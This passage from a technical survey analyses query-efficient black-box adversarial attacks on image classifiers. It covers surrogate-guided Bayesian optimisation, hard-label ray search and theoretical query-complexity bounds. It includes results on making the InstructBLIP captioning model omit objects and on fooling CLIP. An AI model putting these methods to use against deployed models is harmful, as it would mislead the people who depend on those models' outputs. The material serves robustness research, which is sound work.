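SWITCH, an attack from 2020, relies on the surrogate even more directly. It takes a step along the surrogate's gradient and considers the opposite step if f does not rise. This makes sense if f is close to linear over one step, since one of the two directions must then increase it.

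The surrogate can also learn during the attack. LeBA, introduced in *Learning Black-Box Attackers with Transferable Priors and Query Feedback* (2020), alternates between attacking the surrogate and querying the target, and uses the target's answers to update the surrogate. The updated surrogate can then reduce the number of queries needed for new images. This method combines the second and third views.

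TREMBA, also from 2020, learns an embedding that turns a short list of numbers into a full-sized change to the image. The attacker then uses queries to search over those numbers. Cheng, Miao and colleagues object that such methods need an extra training dataset, which an attacker may not have. *Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models* (2026) makes the broader criticism that many attacks with prior knowledge depend on either transfer from a surrogate or additional training.

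### Using the surrogate as a starting guess

A gradient describes the surrogate only near one image, although the attacker can evaluate f′ anywhere. Cheng, Miao and colleagues therefore use the whole function. Their attack, prior-guided Bayesian optimisation (P-BO), fits a Gaussian process whose prior mean is f′ instead of a constant. The prediction at a new image x is

m(x) = f′(x) + k(x, X) K⁻¹ (y − y′)

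where y contains the target's answers for the queried images X, and y′ contains the surrogate's losses for the same images. The last term predicts the residual from the errors the surrogate has made so far. The variance is the same as without a surrogate.

Suppose the target returns −1 for an image where the surrogate's loss is −1.5, so the residual is 0.5. A second image has a surrogate loss of −1.2 and a correlation of 0.8 with the first, so the prediction is −1.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = −0.8. A third image has a correlation of only 0.1 with the first but a surrogate loss of 0.3, so the prediction is 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.35. Because this is above zero, the model predicts that the third image will fool the target. With a constant prior mean, the attacker would have had no particular reason to try it.

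In high dimensions, where a Gaussian process predicts its prior mean almost everywhere, this gives the attacker a way to tell distant images apart.

P-BO starts with ten random queries. It then repeatedly queries the image with the highest value of m(x) + βs(x), where s is the standard deviation and β is 3 in the experiments. The attacker has the gradients of both f′ and the Gaussian process, so finding this image takes no queries and is in effect a white-box attack on a corrected copy of the surrogate.

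### How the guarantee depends on the residual

The regret of a query is how far its value falls below the highest value of f in the perturbation ball. Cheng, Miao and colleagues prove that the average regret over T queries is at most

‖f − f′‖ × √(8γ / (T log(1 + σ⁻²)))

The norm ‖·‖, defined by the covariance function k, measures how strongly a function varies. γ is the most information that T answers could provide. The proof assumes a small noise level σ in the model, even though the answers are exact. Ordinary Bayesian optimisation has the same bound with ‖f‖ in place of ‖f − f′‖.

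The proof has three steps:

1. At every image, the prediction differs from f by at most ‖f − f′‖ × s(x).
2. If β equals ‖f − f′‖, then m(x) + βs(x) is never below f(x). The attacker queries the image where this sum is largest, so the sum there is at least the maximum of f. The regret is therefore at most 2‖f − f′‖ × s(x).
3. Each answer reduces the uncertainty around it, so the standard deviations at the queried images cannot all stay large once the answers have provided most of the available information. Adding them up gives the bound.

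The attacker does not know ‖f − f′‖, so cannot set β as the proof requires. The bound is also weak for small budgets. If T images can be far enough apart for their values to be almost uncorrelated, γ is about T log(1 + σ⁻²)/2, and the bound becomes 2‖f − f′‖ for any such T. More queries then do not improve the guarantee, as the covering argument would suggest, but a better surrogate does.

### When a surrogate is worse than none

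The bound improves on ordinary Bayesian optimisation only if ‖f − f′‖ is smaller than ‖f‖. This is a demanding condition in high dimensions. Let f(x) = w·x and f′(x) = w′·x, where w and w′ have length 1. With a covariance function that depends only on distance, the norms are proportional to the lengths of these vectors, and

|w − w′|² = 2 − 2 w·w′

The distance |w − w′| is at most 1 only if the cosine w·w′ is at least 0.5. Two random directions in 3,072 dimensions typically have a cosine of magnitude about 0.02, so |w − w′| is about √2. Subtracting an unrelated surrogate therefore leaves a residual about 41% larger than f. Even a surrogate with a cosine of 0.05, which an attacker estimating a gradient on ImageNet would need hundreds of queries to reach, raises this bound by about 38%.

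P-BO solves the problem by using λf′ as the prior mean, where λ is a different weight from the one in P-RGF. For two linear functions with cosine c, the best λ is c, and the residual shrinks to √(1 − c²) times the size of f. An unrelated surrogate gets a weight near zero, so it does no harm. The same holds for other functions if their inner product under k replaces the cosine.

Since f is unknown, the attacker has to estimate λ from the answers. Among all functions that pass through the observed residuals, the smoothest one has squared norm

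(y − λy′)ᵀ K⁻¹ (y − λy′)

P-BO chooses the λ that minimizes this quantity. The same λ makes the answers most probable under the Gaussian process. If the queried images are nearly uncorrelated, the choice amounts to ordinary regression of the target's losses on the surrogate's. The estimate of λ is rough when there are few answers, because the true residual may vary much more than the smoothest function that fits them. P-BO refits λ before every new query.

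### What P-BO achieved

The main experiments were untargeted attacks with 1,000 queries per image. The surrogate was a Wide ResNet for CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-152 for ImageNet. Each cell shows the success rate and the average number of queries in successful attacks.

| Dataset and target | P-RGF | Bayesian optimisation, no surrogate network | P-BO, λ = 1 | P-BO, fitted λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 98.4%, 55 | 99.6%, 83 | 99.9%, 16 | 100%, 15 |
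| CIFAR-10, DenseNet-121 | 95.8%, 76 | 99.7%, 93 | 99.7%, 25 | 100%, 19 |
| CIFAR-10, SENet-18 | 98.3%, 49 | 99.7%, 81 | 99.9%, 14 | 100%, 14 |
| ImageNet, Inception-v3 | 72.9%, 186 | 89.2%, 169 | 60.8%, 186 | 91.4%, 115 |
| ImageNet, MobileNet-v2 | 84.9%, 159 | 97.8%, 133 | 78.7%, 136 | 98.7%, 95 |
| ImageNet, ViT-B/16 | 52.7%, 222 | 77.5%, 219 | 43.9%, 223 | 83.6%, 189 |

On CIFAR-10, the surrogate reduced the average number of queries by about four fifths. On ImageNet, giving the surrogate full weight was much worse than using no surrogate, but giving it the fitted weight was modestly better.

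The fitted weights agree well with the theory. By the fifth round, λ was about 0.8 on CIFAR-10 and 0.4 on ImageNet. P-BO rescales both losses to the same spread, so λ can serve as a rough estimate of the cosine. At full weight, a surrogate with a cosine of 0.8 leaves a residual 0.63 times the size of f, but one with a cosine of 0.4 leaves a residual 1.10 times the size of f, which is worse than using no surrogate. With the best weights, the residuals are 0.60 and 0.92 times the size of f, which would explain why the surrogate helped so much less on ImageNet.

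The median successful attack on CIFAR-10 took 11 queries. The first ten were random, so at least half of the successful attacks finished by the first non-random query. By then the Gaussian process had little information for correcting the surrogate, so many of these attacks were probably close to pure transfer.

On ImageNet, the corrections more than doubled the success rate. Cheng, Miao and colleagues also tested a version that repeatedly attacked the surrogate and ignored the target's answers. It fooled Inception-v3 on 39.8% of images and ViT-B/16 on 25.6%. The full method, searching over the same coarse patterns, fooled them on 94.4% and 88.2%.

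Those coarse patterns also reduce the surrogate's advantage. Bayesian optimisation with coarse patterns and no surrogate network fooled Inception-v3 on 94.1% of images using an average of 104 queries, which is better than P-BO at full resolution. Adding the surrogate raised the success rate by only 0.3 percentage points, though it cut the average to 81 queries.

Another comparison tested whether the attacker needs the whole function f′ or only its best point. The method π-BO concentrates the search around the image that most fools the surrogate. On CIFAR-10 its median was 11 or 12 queries, about the same as P-BO's, but its average was between 49 and 78. The rest of f′ seems to have helped with hard images, though the best point was enough for easy ones.

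The surrogate made a larger difference in targeted attacks. Across 900 combinations of a CIFAR-10 image and a chosen wrong label, P-BO succeeded between 97.1% and 99.2% of the time, using 33 to 55 queries on average. Without a surrogate, Bayesian optimisation succeeded between 74.1% and 82.7% of the time, using 223 to 244 queries on average.

P-BO also worked on models that caption images. With MiniGPT-4 as the surrogate, it made InstructBLIP omit the main object from its caption for 95.8% of 120 images, using 13 queries on average. Without a surrogate, the rate was 68.3%. The permitted change was 16/255, twice as large as on CIFAR-10.

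The choice of surrogate mattered little among ordinary CIFAR-10 networks. Replacing the Wide ResNet with VGG-16 or EfficientNet-B0 kept the average between 16 and 20 queries. A surrogate trained to resist adversarial examples was much less useful against ordinary targets, with averages between 59 and 66 queries. Using robust surrogates against robust targets raised the success rate on one target from 26.1% to 36.2%, but most attacks on these targets still failed.

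### Surrogates when the target returns only labels

With hard-label access, the attacker usually searches for the direction in which the label flips closest to the original image. Ma, Xu and colleagues (2025) showed how a surrogate can help with this search in *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-Label Attacks with Transfer-Based Priors*. The attacker first finds the point where the surrogate's label flips in the current direction. At that point, the attacker computes the gradient, with respect to the direction, of the surrogate's margin between the right class and the highest-scoring wrong one. This gradient is proportional to the gradient of the distance at which the surrogate's label flips, and computing it takes no target queries.

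The attacker also tries random directions. For each one, a single query shows whether tilting the current direction that way brings the boundary closer or moves it further away, but not by how much. The expected squared cosine from q such queries is

(1 + (2/π)(q − 1)) / d

which is about 64% of what exact slopes would give. A surrogate gradient with a cosine of 0.05 on an image with 268,203 inputs is therefore worth about 1,050 label queries instead of 670.

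The simplest way to combine the surrogate's direction with the random ones is to give each of them a plus or minus sign and add them up. This wastes a good surrogate, because with 200 directions, even a perfect one would give the estimate a cosine of only 1/√200, or about 0.07, with the true gradient. A better method, Prior-OPT, merges the random directions into one. It then uses extra queries to measure the slope along this merged direction and along each surrogate's gradient, and weights each direction by its slope.

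Xu and colleagues extended this in an attack called PARS-OPT, which adds momentum by estimating the gradient slightly ahead of the current direction. ARS-OPT is the same attack without a surrogate. The table shows the average straight-line distance between the original and adversarial images in attacks on the ImageNet classifier Inception-v4. Smaller is better, and an attack, whether untargeted or targeted, counts as successful if the distance is below about 16.4.

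| Attack | Surrogate networks | Untargeted, 2,000 queries | Untargeted, 10,000 queries | Targeted, 2,000 queries | Targeted, 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-OPT | None | 48.2 | 8.8 | 65.2 | 16.3 |
| Prior-OPT | One | 18.1 | 4.0 | 49.8 | 19.8 |
| Prior-OPT | Two | 13.4 | 3.1 | 42.6 | 18.0 |
| ARS-OPT | None | 46.6 | 9.3 | 65.5 | 12.7 |
| PARS-OPT | Two | 9.9 | 3.1 | 43.9 | 12.3 |
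| CGBA-H, coarse patterns | None | 15.1 | 4.1 | 56.3 | 11.6 |
| ARS-OPT, coarse patterns | None | 25.0 | 3.9 | 59.2 | 7.4 |
| PARS-OPT, coarse patterns | Two | 20.5 | 3.5 | 55.3 | 8.3 |

In untargeted attacks with 2,000 queries, using two surrogates reduced the distance from 46.6 to 9.9. Surrogates also helped in attacks on CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text. PARS-OPT succeeded on 48.7% of images with 2,000 queries and 78.8% with 10,000, compared with 16.2% and 30.7% for ARS-OPT.

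Using several surrogates can help because, when their gradients are perpendicular, the squared cosines of their angles with the target's gradient add up. Against the Swin Transformer, Prior-OPT reached an average distance of 39.4 after 2,000 queries with one surrogate, 18.0 with two and 12.1 with five. The first surrogate was a convolutional network and the second, ConViT, a type of transformer, so the large gain from adding the second may come more from its resemblance to the target than from the number of surrogates. Against ResNet-101, a ResNet-50 surrogate alone gave a distance of 7.1, and using five surrogates only reduced this to 5.4.

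The advantage disappeared in long targeted attacks. After 20,000 queries on Inception-v4, ARS-OPT with coarse patterns and no surrogate reached the smallest distance. Against the Swin Transformer, it was the best attack from 4,000 queries onwards. One likely reason is that a direction leading to the chosen class on the target may lead to a different class on the surrogate. Ma and colleagues then have to substitute another class before they can compute the surrogate's gradient, so the gradient no longer quite matches the original attack.

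## Whether finding one bad input is easier than learning the function

The estimation bounds apply to learning f across the perturbation ball, but an attack needs only one input where f is above zero. If finding such an input is much easier than learning f, the bounds are mainly a problem for the second view. If it is just as hard, attacks with few queries can succeed only if the target has helpful structure or the attacker already knows something about it.

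### From a good model to a good input

Finding a high value of f is never harder than learning f everywhere. Suppose a surrogate f̂ differs from f by at most e at every point of the ball. The attacker picks the input x̂ where f̂ is highest, while the true maximum of f is at x*. Then

f(x̂) ≥ f̂(x̂) − e ≥ f̂(x*) − e ≥ f(x*) − 2e

The first and last steps use the error limit, and the middle step holds because x̂ maximises f̂. So the value of f at x̂ is at most 2e below its maximum. Wang, Balakrishnan and Singh (2018) also show this in *Optimization of Smooth Functions with Noisy Observations*. If the maximum of f is 0.5 and the surrogate is accurate to within 0.2, then f(x̂) is at least 0.1, which is enough to fool the target.

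A surrogate can lead to x* even if it is wrong by any amount over most of the ball, as long as it doesn't rate any other input above x*. Finding x* could therefore be much easier than learning the function.

### One bump in one of many cells

Finding one bad input is no easier than learning the function in the worst case. Suppose the ball is divided into cells of side h, and f is slightly negative and constant everywhere except in one cell, where a smooth bump of height about h^α lifts it above zero. Until a query lands in that cell, every answer is the same, so the answers don't help the attacker choose the next query. The attacker needs to search about half the cells for an even chance of success. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 dimensions, so even with cells half as wide as the ball, there are 2^3,072 of them, or about 10^925. The probability that 1,000 queries would find the bump is about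 10^−922.

The count is the same as in the many-bump construction, so with noisy answers the error in finding the maximum falls no faster than Stone's rate, n^(−α/(2α+d)), up to logarithmic factors. Wang and colleagues call this surprising because optimisation looks easier than learning the function.

The single-bump function is still very easy to learn on average. A surrogate that predicts the same constant everywhere is exactly right on all but about 10^−925 of the ball, but it is useless for the attack. Low average error therefore doesn't guarantee that a surrogate will help an attacker.

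### How fast the near-optimal region shrinks

A nearly flat function with one hidden bump is an unusual target. Wang and colleagues therefore asked how hard it is to optimise functions close to a particular reference function f₀, an approach called local minimax analysis. (They minimise f, but the results are the same for a maximum.) Their measure of difficulty is the volume of the region where f₀ is within η of its maximum. If this volume shrinks like η^β as η gets smaller, the best possible error after n noisy queries is of order

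n^(−α/(2α+d−αβ))

again ignoring logarithms. A larger β means a faster rate.

The formula follows from counting bumps again. A bump of height η has width η^(1/α) and volume η^(d/α). It can change the location of the maximum only if it sits where f₀ is already within about η of the top, and that region has room for η^β / η^(d/α) such bumps. Telling whether a bump is present takes about 1/η² queries when the noise has standard deviation 1. Multiplying gives

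n = η^(−(2 + d/α − β))

and solving for η gives the rate. The attacker can ignore bumps elsewhere, since they are too low to matter.

For a constant reference function, every point is near-optimal however small η is, so β = 0 and the rate is the worst-case one. An upside-down quadratic bowl is the opposite extreme. At a distance t from the peak, the function drops by about t², so the region within η of the top has radius √η and volume η^(d/2). With α = 2 and β = d/2, αβ cancels d, and the rate is n^(−1/2) in any number of dimensions. Only about one bump fits in the region at any scale. The table compares these cases in ten dimensions with α = 2.

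| Reference function | β | Rate at n = 1,000 | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0 | 0.37 | 128 times |
| Curved in five directions, flat in five | 2.5 | 0.22 | 23 times |
| Quadratic bowl | 5 | 0.03 | 4 times |

The true function only has to be close to the reference function, which can have several separate peaks as long as each is rounded.

The bowl's rate omits a constant that depends on the dimension. For strongly convex functions with α = 2, the best known upper bound on the error contains a factor of d, according to *Gradient-free stochastic optimization of derivatives under strong convexity* (2026). If the error is about d/√n, it falls below 1 only when n exceeds d², or 9.4 million queries for a CIFAR-10 image. Shamir (2012) proved in *On the Complexity of Bandit and Derivative-Free Stochastic Convex Optimization* that with noisy answers the number of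 queries must grow at least as fast as d². Assuming a bowl therefore removes the exponential dependence on dimension, but the remaining quadratic dependence still requires far more than 1,000 queries.

Most classifiers return exact answers, so one query per possible bump is enough. For a bowl, the number of possible bumps stays about the same at every scale, so the error should shrink by a constant factor with each batch of queries. This agrees with the guarantee by Cheng, Wu and Zhu for strongly convex functions. It is less clear how large the batches must be. *Near-Optimal Lower Bounds for Randomized Algorithms in Exact Value Zeroth-Order Convex Optimization* (2026) describes the best joint dependence on dimension and accuracy as unresolved even for standard convex problems.

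### Why adaptive queries gain

The fast rates require the attacker to choose queries in response to earlier answers. Wang and colleagues prove them with an algorithm that works in about log₂ n rounds. In each round it samples at random from the remaining region, fits local polynomials to the answers, and computes an upper and a lower limit for f at each point. It then discards every point whose upper limit is below the highest lower limit, which shrinks the region's volume by a constant factor each round.

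Uniform sampling cannot concentrate queries near a function's peak. In ten dimensions, the region within half a round hill's radius of its peak has 1/1,024 of the hill's volume, so about one in 1,000 uniform queries over the hill lands there. An adaptive attacker can put most of its queries in that region. Wang and colleagues prove that with uniform queries the rate stays at n^(−α/(2α+d)) however large β is.

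This gives some support to the second view, since the algorithm is a statistical surrogate that the attacker refits as the search narrows. However, the algorithm is a tool for proofs, since it requires the smoothness of f as an input and compares points on a grid of at least about n^(3d) points, or 10^90 for 1,000 queries in ten dimensions. The theory also gives no value of β for a neural network's loss, and its guarantees hold only when n is large enough for the dimension.

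### Any input past the threshold

All of these results measure the distance from the maximum, which an attacker does not need to reach. Suppose the inputs that fool the target fill a fraction μ of the perturbation ball. Each uniformly random query succeeds with probability μ, so random search takes 1/μ queries on average. With μ = 1%, that is 100 queries, and the chance that at least one of 300 queries succeeds is 95%. For a given μ, these numbers do not depend on the dimension or smoothness of f.

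The number of queries needed then depends on μ. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested 229 trained classifiers with random perturbations. For an ordinary ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, random changes of up to 0.03 per input left correctly classified images correct 97.64% of the time. That makes μ 2.36% on average, which would suggest about 42 queries per image.

This average is misleading because most of the successful perturbations belonged to about a tenth of the images. For the other 89.8%, μ was at most 1%, so they account for at most 0.9 of the 2.36 percentage points, or less than 40%. Random search would work quickly on that tenth of the images but might take any number of queries on the rest. Adversarial examples still existed for practically every image, since strong attacks reduced the same network's accuracy to 0%.

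Training a network to resist attacks reduces μ further. A ResNet-18 trained on adversarial examples stayed correct under 99.63% of the random perturbations, although a strong attack still cut its accuracy from 83.8% to 46.3%.

μ can also be astronomically small when an attack is easy. Take a linear objective on a CIFAR-10 image, with weights of equal size, and suppose the attacker needs a tenth of the largest rise possible within the ball. A random change would have to be 9.6 standard deviations better than average, which happens less than once in 10^21 tries. But slopes measured along about 50 random directions typically give a good enough estimate of the gradient to get there in a single step. The figure 1/μ is therefore an upper limit on the queries an attacker needs. A small μ does not make a target safe.

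Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, use scores to guide a search towards very rare inputs. Their method, multi-level splitting, starts with 10,000 random points and keeps the 10% with the highest scores. It copies these to restore the original number, moves each copy at random without letting its score fall below the lowest score kept, and repeats. Each round reaches a region about a tenth as large as the previous one, so the number of rounds grows with the logarithm of 1/μ.

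The test of splitting used 172 properties of a small collision-detection network, all known to have violations. Plain random sampling with 10^10 points missed the violations of eight properties, but splitting found all of them. With the settings used, each round of splitting took about ten million evaluations, far more than an attacker can send, but the purpose was to estimate μ accurately, not just to find one bad input.

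Splitting relies on inputs with high scores being near inputs with even higher scores. If f is flat except for a single hidden bump, all the starting points have the same score, so splitting chooses among them arbitrarily. Hard-label access creates the same problem near the original image, where inputs all get the same label. How much an attacker can improve on 1/μ queries depends on whether f increases towards its adversarial examples. The success of attacks that repeatedly move to higher-scoring inputs suggests that it usually does.

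### Regret bounds for Gaussian-process optimisation

An attacker who uses Bayesian optimisation makes a different assumption about f, namely that its norm under the covariance function is at most some number B. This is the norm that appeared in the guarantee for P-BO. Scarlett, Bogunovic and Cevher (2017), in *Lower Bounds on Regret for Noisy Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization*, proved limits for this setting that hold for every method. To bring the average shortfall of the final answer, called the simple regret, down to r, the number of queries must be at least of order

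(σ²/r²) × (B/r)^(d/ν)

for a Matérn covariance function with parameter ν. The proof hides a single bump of height 2r in one of many positions, spaced so that no input can be within r of the maximum for two positions at once. Finding a good input then amounts to identifying the position.

With σ and B equal to 1, solving for r gives n^(−ν/(2ν+d)), which is Stone's rate with ν in place of α. The attacks described earlier use ν = 5/2. In 1,000 dimensions, the rate is then 0.983 after 1,000 queries, compared with 1 after a single query. If the constants can be ignored, 1,000 queries therefore reduce the regret on the worst function in the class by less than 2%, and halving the regret takes 2^402 (about 10^121) times as many queries.

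The constants matter, however. For the squared-exponential covariance function, which describes smoother functions, the corresponding bound is

(σ²/r²) × (log(B/r))^(d/2)

In 1,000 dimensions, with σ and B again equal to 1, this formula gives 10^183 queries for a regret of 0.1 and 10^−18 of a query for a regret of 0.4. Neither number is a usable estimate. Scarlett and colleagues treat the dimension as fixed while the regret becomes small, and the constants may depend on d. *On Lower Bounds for Standard and Robust Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization* (Cai and Scarlett, 2021) states this dependence and gives a simpler proof. The bounds show how the number of queries needed grows as an attacker demands more accuracy, but they do not give a minimum at d = 1,000 and n = 1,000.

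Upper bounds have the same weakness at small budgets. In *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting*, Srinivas, Kakade and colleagues (2009) analysed the query rule that P-BO uses and bounded its cumulative regret, the sum of the shortfalls of all the queries. For linear functions the bound is of order d√n, or about 32,000 at d = 1,000 and n = 1,000, but the total cannot exceed 2,000 if f stays between −1 and 1.

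Cumulative regret is also an odd measure for an attack. It suits a task such as choosing advertisements, where every poor choice loses money. Every failed query sets an attacker back equally, however low its value, and the attacker needs only one success.

Real networks fit these assumptions poorly. The upper bounds do not strictly apply to the many networks that use ReLU units, because these units produce kinks throughout the input space, and functions with a finite norm under either covariance function have no kinks. The lower bounds use the same unusual target as before, a single hidden bump.

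### Query complexity: attacking a trained classifier

*Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks* (Głuch and Urbanke, 2020) considers a random classifier instead of a worst-case function. A known learning algorithm produces the classifier from m random training examples. The attacker knows the algorithm, the data distribution and the correct labels, and has unlimited computing power, but does not know which examples the classifier was trained on. After querying the classifier on q inputs, the attacker must commit to a rule for perturbing every possible input by a limited amount.

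The attack succeeds if this rule causes at least half the errors that an attacker with full knowledge of the classifier could cause. The query complexity is the smallest number of queries q that lets the attack succeed for at least 99% of training sets.

Their main lower bound comes from counting answers. In a two-class task, q labels have at most 2^q possible combinations, so the attacker can end up with at most 2^q different rules. If no single rule works against more than a fraction p of the classifiers that training might have produced, then 2^q rules work against at most 2^q × p of them. Reaching 99% therefore requires

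q ≥ log₂(0.99/p)

If every rule works against at most one classifier in a million, the attacker needs at least 20 queries. Głuch and Urbanke describe this bound in terms of the entropy of the decision boundary, or how unpredictable the boundary is to someone who doesn't know the training set.

The bound also shows how transfer helps under the third view. A rule built entirely from a surrogate network uses no queries to the target. If the rule works against half the networks that the target's training procedure could have produced, p is at least 0.5 and the lower bound is one query.

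Nearest-neighbour classifiers, which give each input the label of the closest training example, are much less predictable. Głuch and Urbanke studied a two-dimensional task in which the two classes lie on parallel line segments of length m, with about one training example per unit of length on each. The boundary between the segments is jagged, and its shape at any point depends only on the examples nearby. Queries in one stretch give no information about distant stretches, as with the independent bumps in the minimax proofs, so the query complexity is at least of order m. If a classifier instead separates the segments with a straight line, an attacker can locate the line with two binary searches, however many examples the classifier was trained on.

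For neural networks, Głuch and Urbanke considered data on two concentric spheres in d dimensions and a network with one hidden layer that squares its inputs. The network's decision boundary is an ellipsoid, which takes about d² numbers to describe, so they expect about d² queries to be enough for an attack. They argue that at least on the order of d queries are necessary, because the data look the same from every direction and the attacker cannot guess how the ellipsoid is oriented. For d = 500, the range is roughly 500 to 250,000 queries, ignoring constants.

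The proof of the lower bound covers only a simplified model, in which the network's errors form a single randomly placed cap on one of the spheres. The extension to several caps depends partly on a conjecture, and the step from caps to the actual network is also conjectural. Both this bound and the one for nearest neighbours also assume that the attacker must cause a fixed share of the possible errors, and this share may be well above half.

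Another theorem in the study links security to accuracy and shows how little the general bounds imply for ordinary networks. It gives a query complexity of at least log₂(η/(3Cδ)), where δ is the classifier's ordinary error rate and η is its error rate under the best attack. Across training sets, the probability of an error at any one input near the data is at most C times δ. The standard ResNet-18 in *PRBench* has δ = 5.15% and η = 100%, so the formula gives fewer than three queries even with C = 1. C is probably much larger than 1, because adversarial examples often transfer between networks, and this would reduce the bound to zero.

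The definition also does not fit most attacks with small budgets. Under it, the attacker must finish querying before committing to a rule for all inputs, as Papernot and colleagues did when they trained a substitute. Square Attack and P-BO send new queries for each image, so a high query complexity in this sense does not rule them out. The counting argument does not carry over to score-based access either, because a probability can convey much more than one bit.

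### An attacker who must never miss

*Black-box Certification and Learning under Adversarial Perturbations* (Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner, 2020) sets a stricter standard. Given a set of inputs, a "perfect" adversary must find an adversarial example for every input that has one. Query complexity is the number of labels the adversary needs to do this, as a function of the number of inputs.

This standard can make very simple classifiers impossible to attack. Suppose the target divides the plane with a straight line, and the permitted perturbations form a disc. The line may cut off a sliver of the disc too thin to contain any queried point, so no fixed number of queries is always enough. If the permitted region is a diamond, four queries suffice, because any line that cuts it separates at least one corner from the centre. If the region is a disc but the attacker may search a disc with a 1% larger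 radius, 23 queries at the corners of a regular polygon will find an adversarial example whenever the original disc contains one.

Tolerance does not help if a classifier gives one label to a single point and the other label to everything else. This is the hidden bump with zero width, and no finite number of queries guarantees finding it.

Ashtiani and colleagues also connect attacks with training, for a broad group of classifier types and assuming that a perfectly robust classifier exists. If a perfect adversary needs only a fixed number of queries per input, all within the permitted perturbations, then learning a robust classifier takes little more data than learning an ordinary one. So where robust learning needs far more data, no perfect adversary is that efficient.

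An attacker who fails on one image in a hundred is still a serious threat. The impossible cases all depend on adversarial examples that occupy almost none of the perturbation ball, and such an attacker loses very little by missing them. Never missing an adversarial example matters more to an auditor, who has to establish that none exists.

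## Whether real objectives have fewer dimensions than they seem to

The worst-case bounds assume only that f is smooth. If f also has a simpler structure, a smaller number can replace the dimension d in the rates, and one could learn much more about f from a modest number of queries.

### Functions built from simple parts

An additive function is a sum of functions of one input each:

f(x) = f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f_d(x_d)

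Suppose d = 100 and no part has a second derivative larger than 1. An attacker who gets exact answers can query the corner of the unit cube where every input is 0, then raise each input in turn to 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, keeping the others at 0. After 1,001 queries, the attacker knows each part at eleven points, up to a shared constant. Joining these points with straight lines gives an error of at most 0.00125 per part, so at most 0.125 for f anywhere in the cube. About 1.4 times as many queries would halve this error bound.

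Without additivity, it would take about 2^50 times as many queries. Kohler (2013) proved in *Optimal global rates of convergence for noiseless regression estimation problems* that adaptive queries cannot improve on this rate, even for the average error.

Stone showed in 1985 that additive functions can be learned from noisy answers at the one-dimensional rate, n^(−α/(2α+1)), whatever d is. If a function depends on only k combinations of the inputs, such as three weighted sums of all the pixels, the rate is n^(−α/(2α+k)), even if the attacker doesn't know the weights.

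Schmidt-Hieber (2017), in *Nonparametric regression using deep neural networks with ReLU activation function*, derived rates like these from a more general assumption, that f is a composition of simpler functions. For example, a function of 100 inputs could combine them in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on for seven levels, using 99 functions of two variables each. A component that depends on t variables and has effective smoothness β contributes an error of n^(−β/(2β+t)), and the component whose error shrinks most slowly sets the rate for f. A rough function at a later level reduces the effective smoothness of everything before it. Adding up 100 numbers doesn't slow the rate, because addition is infinitely smooth.

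Schmidt-Hieber proved that suitable deep networks attain this rate up to logarithmic factors, and that no method can do better in most cases of interest. But a method must exploit the structure to attain it. If f depends only on the sum of its inputs, networks attain the one-dimensional rate, but estimates built from wavelets (a standard set of localized waves) still have the slow d-dimensional rate.

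Barron's class, introduced in 1993, instead treats f as a mixture of waves whose total height is at most L. Juditsky and Delyon (2000), in *On Minimax Prediction for Nonparametric Autoregressive Models*, explain that some combination of m waves then approximates f with a mean squared error of at most L²/m in any dimension. Finding the right waves from n noisy answers is harder. In their time-series setting, the squared error falls like √(ln n / n), and their lower bound rules out a substantially faster rate, but the constant in their guarantee still grows exponentially with d.

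The table compares these assumptions for a function of 100 inputs with α = 2 and noisy answers. It gives root-mean-square errors, leaving out constants, and also logarithms except for Barron's class. The surface in the second row is a 20-dimensional set of inputs.

| Assumption | Rate | Rate at n = 1,000 | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothness only | n^(−2/104) | 0.88 | 2^52 times |
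| Inputs on a 20-dimensional surface | n^(−2/24) | 0.56 | 4,096 times |
| Barron's class | (ln n / n)^(1/4) | 0.29 | about 23 times |
| Three unknown directions | n^(−2/7) | 0.14 | 11 times |
| Composition of two-variable functions | n^(−2/6) | 0.10 | 8 times |
| Additive | n^(−2/5) | 0.06 | 5.7 times |

A fast rate for the average error does not guarantee that an attacker will find an adversarial example, because the hidden bump that defeats every search can be a composition. For example, the product of 100 one-variable bumps, each of height 1 and covering a quarter of its input's range, is a single bump of height 1 with about 10^60 possible positions, so 1,000 queries would almost certainly miss it. This is consistent with Schmidt-Hieber's theorem, because guessing zero everywhere has almost no average error. An additive function can't contain a hidden bump like this, because an attacker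 can learn the whole function by changing one input at a time.

### What current theory says about deep networks

These rates are also less useful at small budgets than they appear in the table. Schmidt-Hieber's bound on the squared error includes a factor of log³ n. For an additive function with α = 2 and n = 1,000, the bound is about 1.3 even without its constant. Guessing zero for a function between −1 and 1 gives a squared error of at most 1. He suspects that the logarithms come from the proof, but also that networks may adapt to structure with constants large enough to make the results poor for small samples.

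More recent work has improved the logarithmic factors in the error bounds. Nagler and Langer (2026), in *Optimal neural network approximation of smooth compositional functions*, point out that for ten inputs and α = 1, a factor of (log n)⁴ made an earlier bound increase until n reached about 10^10. Their bound decreases from n = 3 onwards. They also allow each component of a composition to act on a low-dimensional set of inputs, so the bound can benefit from both kinds of structure. *New Approximation Results and Optimal Estimation for Fully Connected Deep Neural Networks* (2025) obtains results for compositional functions using ordinary fully connected networks, whereas Schmidt-Hieber required most of the weights to be zero.

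Most of these guarantees are for the network with the lowest possible training error, which nobody can compute in practice. *Learning of deep neural network regression estimates using gradient descent with pruning* (Kohler, Krzyżak and Molinero Römer, 2026) instead analyses networks trained by gradient descent, with most connections removed at random before training and steps no larger than 1/n. These networks attain the best convergence rate for smooth functions, up to a logarithmic factor, and a faster rate if the inputs lie near a low-dimensional surface.

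Gradient descent does not always work this well. *Stable Minima of ReLU Neural Networks Suffer from the Curse of Dimensionality* (2025) studied the solutions that training with large steps can settle on. In its experiments on two-layer networks, larger steps left more neurons responding to only a small part of the data, and the error grew with the dimension. The two findings are compatible because the result of Kohler et al. depends on much smaller steps. Still, a favourable rate for an ideal network need not hold for one trained in the usual way.

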